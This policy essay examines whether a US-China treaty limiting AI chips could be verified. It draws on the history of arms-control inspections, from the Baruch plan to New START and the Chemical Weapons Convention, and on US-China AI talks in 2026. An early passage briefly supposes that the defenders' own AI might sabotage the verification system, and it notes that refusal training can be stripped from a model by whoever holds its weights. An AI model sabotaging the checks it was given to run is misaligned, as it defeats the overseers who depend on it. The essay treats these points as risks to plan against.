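Scher and Thiergart give the most direct answer to this question, and it is discouraging. They cite a description of today's most dangerous cyber operations, which take about 1,000 people several years and have budgets of up to $1 billion. They suggest that once AI systems match human experts, a leading state's operation might look more like 100,000 such systems working together. Far more states and groups could also mount attacks that only a few can manage now.

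Hardware would be especially vulnerable because it takes years to replace. A sealed processor changes little after it leaves the factory, while an attacker's AI can improve every few months. More advanced AI might also break the encryption that protects a chip's reports, or find new ways to make chips outside the monitored supply chain. Scher and Thiergart conclude that their mechanisms would probably not withstand superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. They think designing for such systems now is probably futile.

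For less extreme systems, they expect AI to also help defenders. It could look for flaws in verification equipment before an enemy does, or improve tests of other models. The defenders would then have to trust their own AI, which might sabotage the system if its goals differed from theirs. Simple methods seem safer. An AI system may find a flaw in a complicated security processor, but it cannot send data through a cable that inspectors have removed. Someone would have to install another cable, which inspectors could find.

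Governments could also agree to train their AI systems to refuse to help break the treaty. Scher and Thiergart put the time needed at "1–100?" years, reflecting how little anyone knows about whether this would work for advanced systems. MIRI notes that no current safeguard stops a determined attacker with a model's weights from removing such training, and a government that wants to cheat will usually have its own models' weights.

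Baker and colleagues are more concerned about the layers that rely on people, because automated engineering leaves fewer witnesses. They expect some human witnesses to remain, such as managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres. AI systems that do engineering work could also be required to report violations. A government could remove this reporting behaviour, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

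The pessimistic assumptions of Harack and colleagues include rapid progress in algorithms, but not AI systems that attack the verification equipment. They do make resistance to extremely sophisticated cyber attacks a research priority for confidential computing. Their five-year estimate is therefore most credible if AI gets better at attacking hardware slowly enough for testers to keep up. A treaty that slowed AI development would give testers more time, but until the equipment is ready, inspectors would have to enforce that slowdown largely through access to buildings, code and people.

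## What inspection have great powers accepted, and why did they refuse the rest?

The nuclear powers have bargained over access for inspectors since 1946, and for forty years Moscow refused almost every foreign inspection on Soviet soil. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute much of this record to the risk that an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may also show it how to defeat the other.

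### Forty years of refusals

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and have wide powers of inspection. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying the bombs first and discussing control afterwards. The commission adopted the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

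Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its mines and laboratories while the United States held the world's only bombs. Moscow feared spies, but it was also building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949, and it may not have wanted any deal that stopped that work.

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies," under which each country would hand over plans of its military bases and let the other photograph it from the air. The Soviet government objected that the Americans would use the flights for spying. A year later, American U-2 planes began photographing the Soviet Union without permission. Equal access would probably have benefited the United States more. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA estimate that mutual inspection would give the Americans more general information than it gave the Soviets, because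 Soviet society was so closed. The CIA expected the Soviets to learn more about atomic research.

The talks on banning nuclear tests came closer to success. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year. The United States, which had earlier asked for as many as 20, reduced its demand to seven. Neither side moved further, and in August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, for which they had failed to agree on inspections.

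Soviet negotiators had called compulsory inspections espionage, and a 1963 American government paper cited by Coe and Vaynman also judged that Moscow mainly feared visitors would find targets for a nuclear strike. That fear explains the reluctance to admit anyone. Domestic politics better explains why the talks stuck between three visits and seven, since a country that can tolerate three can presumably tolerate four more. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed American officials had hinted that would be enough, while Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty.

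The Soviet Union did not object to inspection on principle. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, it let other members inspect any of its Antarctic stations, which held no military secrets.

### What an inspector takes home

A state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival look. Arms races cost both sides a great deal, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely do this. In their model, state B could arm in secret, and state A will reward B for not doing so, as long as A can be confident enough of catching it. If we ignore the lower value of future gains, B will keep the agreement without inspections only if

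(*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)) × *V* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*

Here *s* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *d* is the chance that A detects an unsuccessful attempt, *V* is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, *G* is B's gain if it succeeds, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that A detects B's cheating. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating.

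Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 10%, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *V* is 20. B expects to gain 8 by cheating, so it will comply only if the chance of exposure is at least 40%. A must therefore detect at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. If A's satellites would detect only a fifth of them, A needs inspectors.

But inspectors also learn things that would help A in a war. If they learn enough, A would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement, so B will not allow that much access. A needs a 33% chance of detecting cheating, so no agreement will work if B can safely allow only enough access for a 25% chance. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because B could allow enough access to make detection certain. The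 assumption that enough access makes detection certain suits a missile factory better than a data centre, where even inspectors with full access would rely on methods that nobody has tested against a state.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work but also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear that inspections would expose his security arrangements. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. A treaty partner that refuses to open a data centre could likewise have reasons other than hiding a violation.

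A state may also want to hide weakness. At the disarmament talks of the early 1930s, France wanted inspectors to check any limits on armies and air forces. The British Admiralty objected in 1932 that Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that the country's safety depended on others not knowing this. Britain also feared that France would stop believing its promise of help against Germany. The great powers did limit large warships in 1922 and 1930 without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count.

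Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose these cases for their variety. The cases are good evidence that the trade-off can block agreements, but weaker evidence of how often it is the decisive obstacle.

### Monitors at the factory gate

The Soviet Union's long refusal to accept on-site inspection ended in the late 1980s. In September 1986 Moscow agreed to let other European states and the United States inspect military exercises on its territory. The INF Treaty of December 1987 went much further. By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it while inspectors watched.

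The United States first demanded inspections at any time and place. American officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory. Once Moscow began to accept inspections, the Americans realised that Soviet inspectors could also ask to see stealth aircraft and radar plants. The CIA suggested having no inspections. In 1987 the chief Soviet negotiator offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, when the Americans were asking only to stand at the gate. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse, and some of the later Soviet offers were probably bluffs too. The agreements governments sign are therefore much better evidence of what they will accept than their proposals are.

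The United States and the Soviet Union signed a narrower treaty. It let up to 30 American monitors live beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet monitors live beside a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, for up to 13 years. Each side could also make short-notice visits to sites the other had listed, 20 a year at first and fewer later, but could not demand to see unlisted sites. An AI treaty with the same terms would let inspectors into the declared hall of 10,000 H200s but not into an undeclared hall nearby.

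Votkinsk was especially hard to inspect because it also made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Opening every container would have revealed the permitted missile's design. American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the container, which was enough to tell the two missiles apart. The scanner worked on the same principle as the information barriers described earlier. The Soviets were still nervous about it, and later complained that its images covered a few centimetres more than the two sides had agreed.

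Coe and Vaynman conclude that the new procedures eased the trade-off enough for a deal. But the Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the general staff, warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him. They had come to think the generals were protecting themselves more than the country. Soviet divisions were presumably no better prepared for visitors than three years earlier, so Gorbachev's rise better explains this part of the change.

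Later treaties kept the inspections but gradually simplified them. START, signed in 1991, allowed twelve kinds of inspection and kept resident monitors at missile factories. It also required each side to share most of the data its missiles sent back during test flights. When START expired in December 2009, the American monitors left the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk. Under its successor, New START, Russia only had to give 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory.

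The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that the treaty allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only undeployed equipment. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, and the two governments exchanged lists of weapons and locations.

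A register of AI chips could copy much of this, including serial numbers, lists of sites and short-notice counts, but New START sets no precedent for examining what a chip computes. Its inspections also had a limited chance of detecting cheating. If Russia had loaded extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, and the Americans had spent all ten of their yearly visits to deployed weapons on randomly chosen missiles, they would have had only a 40% chance of finding an overloaded missile that year. The United States therefore also had to rely on satellites and the exchanged data.

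### What replaced New START?

American and Russian inspectors carried out 328 visits under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the visits never resumed. Russia refused inspections in August 2022, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. He said it was absurd to expect Russia to open its bomber bases to the Americans while they were helping Ukraine attack those bases. He had other reasons to put pressure on Washington during the war, but this objection closely fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since access becomes more dangerous when an attack seems likely.

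New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. President Trump called the offer a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

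The offer would not have brought back the inspectors even if both governments had accepted it, because Russia proposed to observe the limits "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The arms-control scholar Nikolai Sokov called such an arrangement largely symbolic for that reason, though he thought it would make the next few years slightly more predictable (quoted in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*).

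Negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* saw hope in reports that the two governments would keep discussing a follow-on agreement. But the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) said in February that there were no active negotiations, and the association's fact sheet on the treaty, last reviewed in April, mentions no successor. The Federation of American Scientists says Washington has cut funding for the offices that would have to implement one.

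New START was the last of several treaties to end, and inspection rights that had taken decades to negotiate were lost within about seven years. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. In 2020 it left the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, a later version of Eisenhower's idea, and Russia followed a year later.

### Inspections with a way out

Great powers have also accepted inspections that they can avoid when it matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all the nuclear material of most countries without nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, but each has voluntarily offered to accept inspections. President Johnson announced the American offer in 1967, partly to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany that inspections would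 put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

The American agreement excludes sites with "direct national security significance", and an additional protocol that took effect in 2009 also lets the United States exclude related places and information. The IAEA chooses which of the offered sites to inspect, and it chooses very few because it has little money to spare. These agreements show that great powers will admit international inspectors. But the five states may legally keep nuclear weapons, so the inspectors are not looking for a violation that would change the balance of power.

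The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was a more serious commitment. The United States and Russia together declared almost 68,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and international inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while the agents were destroyed. Inspectors also regularly visit civilian chemical plants. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, with 12 hours' warning before the inspectors reach the country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it.

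No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, not even Britain after it blamed Russia for the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. An accuser that finds nothing looks foolish and may have to admit inspectors in return. The host can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Under the same rule, a country could easily delete an AI model in that time, although removing 100,000 chips from a data center unnoticed would be much harder.

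The American law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in 1998 also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Parts of the government were already reluctant to accept open inspection in 1984. According to documents cited by Coe and Vaynman, the Defense Secretary's office wanted the United States to propose unhindered access to all government sites that year, but the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected because they did not want the country to propose terms it could not accept itself.

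With biological weapons, Washington rejected inspections altogether. The 1972 convention banning them has no inspectors, and its members spent more than six years drafting a protocol to add some. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would be unlikely to catch a cheat and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The objection predated the new administration of George W. Bush, whose dislike of several other treaties could suggest an ideological motive. According to a history cited by Coe and Vaynman, Washington had already opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, two changes of president earlier, mainly to protect its own research on defence against biological weapons.

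The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets other countries decide whether an on-site inspection goes ahead. An inspection needs 30 votes from the 51 members of the executive council, so 22 members can block one by voting against it or abstaining. This was a compromise between the United States, which wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority objected, and China, which wanted a two-thirds vote in favour, or 34 votes. Nobody has used the procedure, because the treaty is not in force. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

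### What China accepts

China accepts regular inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declares its relevant plants, admits international inspectors to them, and lets inspectors watch the destruction of chemical munitions that Japanese forces had abandoned in China by 1945. When China signed in 1993, it warned against abusing the inspection rules to harm a member's sovereignty or security.

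In the summer of 1993, the United States claimed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually let Saudi officials search the cargo with American experts present. They found no such ingredients, but the United States refused to apologise. The episode gives Chinese officials reason to be wary of inspections based on American intelligence. At the test-ban talks that followed, China tried to stop members from using national intelligence to justify an inspection, though the final treaty allows it.

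China's voluntary agreement with the IAEA dates from 1989. In 2002 China became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an additional protocol into force, seven years before the United States. China's protocol mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The IAEA has inspected a few Chinese sites, including an enrichment plant built with Russian equipment. China used to report figures for its civilian plutonium every year under a voluntary arrangement, but it has published none since those for the end of 2016.

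Perhaps the most useful precedent is a little-known 1997 agreement between China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. They limited their conventional forces within 100 km of their shared borders, exchanged data on them and agreed to inspect one another. So China has let foreign officers inspect its army, but only near the border, and when its relations with those neighbours were improving.

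China refuses even to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons. On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said China would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage", according to Liang. He repeated that the United States and Russia had to make cuts first. In 2020 another Chinese official said China would gladly take part the next day if the United States came down to its level. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in November 2023 but did not continue the talks.

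China does have far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s in 2024, less than half of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each of the other two countries. A smaller force also depends more on concealment. If inspectors learned where China's mobile missiles were, an attacker might hope to destroy most of them in a first strike. The American force is less vulnerable because it is spread across submarines, silos and bombers. This transparency-security trade-off should ease as China's arsenal grows to the more than 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon expects by 2030.

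But secrecy cannot be the only reason, because China also refuses talks about limits that satellites could partly check. A country that is catching up has little reason to sign a treaty that would keep it behind. Whichever side had fewer AI chips could object to a freeze for the same reason, even if the inspections were not intrusive.

### When the civilian version looks the same

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives two reasons, beyond the trade-off itself, why inspection is much easier for some technologies than for others. A technology is hard to monitor if its military and civilian versions look alike, because the verifier has to look more closely. Close inspection does more damage if the technology has many uses, because the inspector learns about much more than the banned weapon. The paper covers 24 technologies, which it counts as 29 cases because some changed over time.

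| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements checked by intelligence or tightly restricted visits |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, space weapons after 1970: almost no agreements |

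They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone", where the only agreement they find is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Space weapons are a good test because the technology changed after the first agreement. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials thought they could recognise a violation from the ground. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to meet and dock with satellites, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Armies and companies were also coming to rely on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

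Vaynman and Volpe also partly disagree with Vaynman's earlier work with Coe about why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 but the superpowers limited missile launchers in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which made inspectors unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe note that a 1962 American intelligence estimate had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites. Analysts could see the rockets but could not tell the military programme from the civilian one. By 1971 military missiles stood in underground silos, while civilian rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The two explanations are compatible, since satellites are more useful when military and civilian equipment look different. They suggest that a state can make verification easier by changing how it deploys its equipment.

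Vaynman and Volpe expect the obstacles to controlling military AI to be insurmountable. They argue that inspectors could tell whether an AI system was military only by examining its inner workings, and that this access would expose secrets throughout the armed forces and the economy. They suggest rules on how states use AI instead, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the harm was done.

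Their evidence bears less directly on chips because they study weapons and leave out components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the omitted technologies would also be hard to distinguish and widely used, and that states have made no agreements limiting them, but add that states had little to gain from trying.

A limit on the number of chips also avoids half the problem, because an inspector counting H200s need not know whether they serve an army or a bank. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers of the 1920s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that inspectors would not have had to tell a lorry from a military transport. But a ban would have damaged their economies far too much, and a tight limit on chips raises the same difficulty. If the limit applied instead to military uses or particular training runs, inspectors would have to find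 out how the chips were being used. That would be less risky if governments kept AI chips away from military sites, just as nuclear inspections are tolerable partly because reactors are separate from other facilities.

### Secrets or politics?

Both theories assume that the two governments would want a deal they could verify. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this willingness has to come first, and that it seems to be missing today. New START's end supports that view. The Trump administration complained that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, according to Liang. Better inspections would not have addressed either complaint.

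Governments also use arms control to gain an advantage over rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that they pursue disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A state seeking advantage may reject a perfectly verifiable limit because limiting that weapon would not help it against its rivals.

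Coe and Vaynman respond to explanations based on domestic politics by arguing that if inspections gave away no secrets, each government could accept enough of them to satisfy the other side's most suspicious politicians. That argument applies to politicians who only fear cheating, but not to those who dislike the limit itself. Many senators who voted against the test-ban treaty in 1999 thought the United States might one day need to test its own warheads, and no amount of access to Russia or China would have changed their minds.

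Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role. It argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to agree, according to the summary on New Books Network. The events of 1987 fit that argument well.

The best evidence that technology matters too comes from talks the same governments held on different weapons at about the same time. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second treaty on long-range missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons made no progress. In the late 1980s they agreed to put resident monitors outside each other's missile plants but again failed to reach an agreement on anti-satellite weapons. Trust between them was presumably the same in both sets of talks. Perhaps they also wanted the missile treaties more, but the records that Vaynman and Volpe cite show that officials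 worried specifically about verification in space.

The trade-off is harder to test when the only evidence that inspections became safer is that leaders began accepting them. The INF case partly avoids this problem because the scanner was a real change that anyone could examine. It let Gorbachev, who already wanted the treaty, answer generals who were worried about the SS-25, but it would probably have stayed in an American laboratory if he had not come to power.

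## How much scrutiny would Washington and Beijing accept now?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious accidents. Neither had publicly offered to let the other check its chips. Any such offer would depend on politics and on what inspectors would learn in a data centre that they would not learn at a missile base.

### Data centres and missile bases

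In some ways data centres should be easier to open to inspectors. Companies run most of them, and customers, suppliers and repair crews already visit. Many hold no military secrets, and satellite images have shown where several of the largest are. International inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, so private ownership alone need not keep them out of data centres.

Private ownership of data centres makes promises of access harder to keep. A government can order its own missile bases opened to inspectors, but to open a company's data centre it needs a law granting access and a remedy for the owner if trade secrets leak. Foreign customers may also object, because their data runs through the same machines.

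Military and civilian work can also share those machines. The hall of 10,000 H200s could screen payments for a bank in the morning and plan supply routes for an army in the afternoon. As Vaynman and Volpe warned, an inspector who examined the work could learn about both. The host could move the army's work to a separate building, but its rival would most want to see that building.

The country that leads in AI has more to reveal to inspectors, whereas in nuclear talks the country with the smaller arsenal had more to fear from them. A Chinese visitor to one of the best American data centres might learn how its engineers connect and cool the chips, while an American visiting a comparable Chinese data centre would probably learn less. Trump put the leading country's view bluntly in September: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI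 safety channel*, 2026).

Unlike Soviet missiles, many of the chips in Chinese data centres were designed by an American company, Nvidia, which also gave the newer ones their digital certificates. That would help American inspectors identify the chips, but it also gives the Chinese host reason to suspect that they have undisclosed functions. A Chinese inspector in Virginia would have no equivalent advantage and would have to rely on Nvidia's own account of its chips. As Chinese companies switch to Huawei, the imbalance shrinks, but American inspectors could identify fewer of the chips in China.

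### What the two governments agreed

Official talks on AI began under President Biden with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

Little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything and that the American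 trade representative said chip export controls had not come up.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the only written commitments. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) covers them in three sentences, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes them. The two countries had set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and would create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. China's State Council published almost the same text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two versions. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) likewise mentions only the dialogue and the channel.

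The main difference is the name. Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, a term Trump prefers, and claims that Xi agreed to use it. Beijing's text still uses "AI". Its foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty would need both sides to agree on a definition of whatever it limited.

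China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would also run the AI dialogue, and that they had already held a first session in September (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The same officials therefore discuss AI accidents and negotiate tariffs. This might help them trade a concession on inspection for one on something else, but it is an unusual arrangement for arms control, which usually needs weapons specialists and years of technical meetings.

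In November the two governments went further in their public statements, but apparently made no new written commitments. On the 10th Bessent said both sides expected to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and Trump announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when they would apply.

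| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, for "SI incidents" | Agreed in September, for "AI incidents" |
| Dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Testing of models | Bessent expected both sides to exchange best practice | Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks |
| Military decisions | Bessent said both leaders want humans involved | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

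The September texts give neither government a way to check the other, since they provide for no chip declarations or inspection visits. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments agreed in principle to "explore" a channel for notifying each other of incidents, but that its scope and operation remain unclear.

The military understanding is weaker still. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included it. Bessent also described it inconsistently. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, he says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version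 would leave minor operations to machines. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

Checking chips would do little to test such a promise. A power meter might show that a military data centre was busy, but not whether an officer had considered the computer's advice or approved it in half a second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A state could then comply with the wording of the agreement while humans decided very little. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was at least narrower, and both governments published it.

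### What does Beijing object to?

China made its most direct statement about monitoring functions in chips on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit within American limits on exports to China, and Washington had agreed a few weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator's notice cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

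The notice points to a difficulty in turning export controls into a treaty system. The Chip Security Act's American sponsors describe it as a modest check on a chip's location, but the Chinese regulator treated the same idea as a reason to suspect the chip. However, the regulator did not object to verification in general, and the functions in question would have reported to Americans, with no comparable reporting to China.

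The H200 is a fuller test, because Washington attached conditions to its sale. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, officials consider applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where previously they would normally have refused. Mondaq (2026) sets out what the seller has to supply:

- an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' performance before export;
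- the seller must hand over the Chinese buyer's procedures for vetting its own customers;
- the application must name remote users in China and seven other places, with their owners;
- it must describe the physical security at the site where the chips will go.

The seller must also certify that the total processing power it exports to China is less than half of what it ships for use in the United States. For example, if it had shipped a million chips of one type to American customers, it could export fewer than 500,000 chips of that type to China. This is a crude limit on relative computing power, and the main evidence of compliance is the seller's own sales records.

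The conditions are about as close as the two countries have come to declarations of chips and their users. But they apply to a customer, Washington alone judges the answers, and it offers Beijing no information about American data centres in return.

Hardly any chips have been delivered under these terms. Licensing records published by a House committee chairman show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, and that none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Stan gives a smaller total, about ten companies with up to 75,000 chips each, which is hard to reconcile with the 150,000 that the records show for Tencent alone. By July an American trade official still put deliveries at "very few". In September Chinese customs was still blocking H200s that Washington had licensed, and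 Nvidia has since halted shipments.

The blockade probably reflects both industrial policy and security concerns about American scrutiny, and nothing either government has published shows which matters more. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent attributed the lack of orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, and he thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind". Blocking imports protects Huawei's market whether or not the H200 has a back door. Chinese developers have also been renting restricted American chips in other countries' data centres, so they at least seem willing to run their work on them.

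If the 880,000 approved chips had arrived in China, American officials would know more about the country's computing power than they do now, because each chip would have had a known buyer and a described site. The approved chips outnumber Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

Beijing is much more receptive to AI safety in general. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. He made the same appeal in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to prepare an action plan for the overall relationship. Yet Stan notes that by mid-September Beijing had described the American industry's own proposal for a slowdown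 as fearmongering.

China's foreign ministry calls the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). If China ever accepted inspectors, it might therefore prefer them to work for an international body, though nobody in its government has said so publicly. China's cautious record under the chemical weapons treaty suggests that it would want firm limits on what inspectors could demand.

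Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In September 2024 Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, who were not speaking for Beijing, joined Western colleagues in calling for independent research on verification. The call came in a statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings.

Scholars closer to the diplomacy have worried more about keeping the talks going. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told the news agency AFP in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24. In November he told The Straits Times that summits become valuable once they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

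Both governments have largely followed Sun's first piece of advice. Beijing's account of Shenzhen calls for coordination on AI safety but does not address chip controls. Leaving chips out of the talks makes it easier to agree on general principles, but it also prevents the two sides from discussing how to verify limits on chips.

### What does Washington demand of others?

At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this remark with Xi's appeal for cooperation on safety. According to The Daily Jagran's transcript, Trump also called AI "almost completely good" in the speech and said the United States had to manage its "bad elements" carefully. A day later he promised joint guardrails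 with Xi.

These positions may be more consistent than they sound. Trump's objection to a global regulator would rule out a new UN inspectorate, but a bargain between two presidents would not need one. His objection to anything that controls or stifles AI would rule out most of the limits worth verifying. Before the September meeting, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The safest guess is that he would accept shared precautions that leave American companies free to grow, and that he has decided little else.

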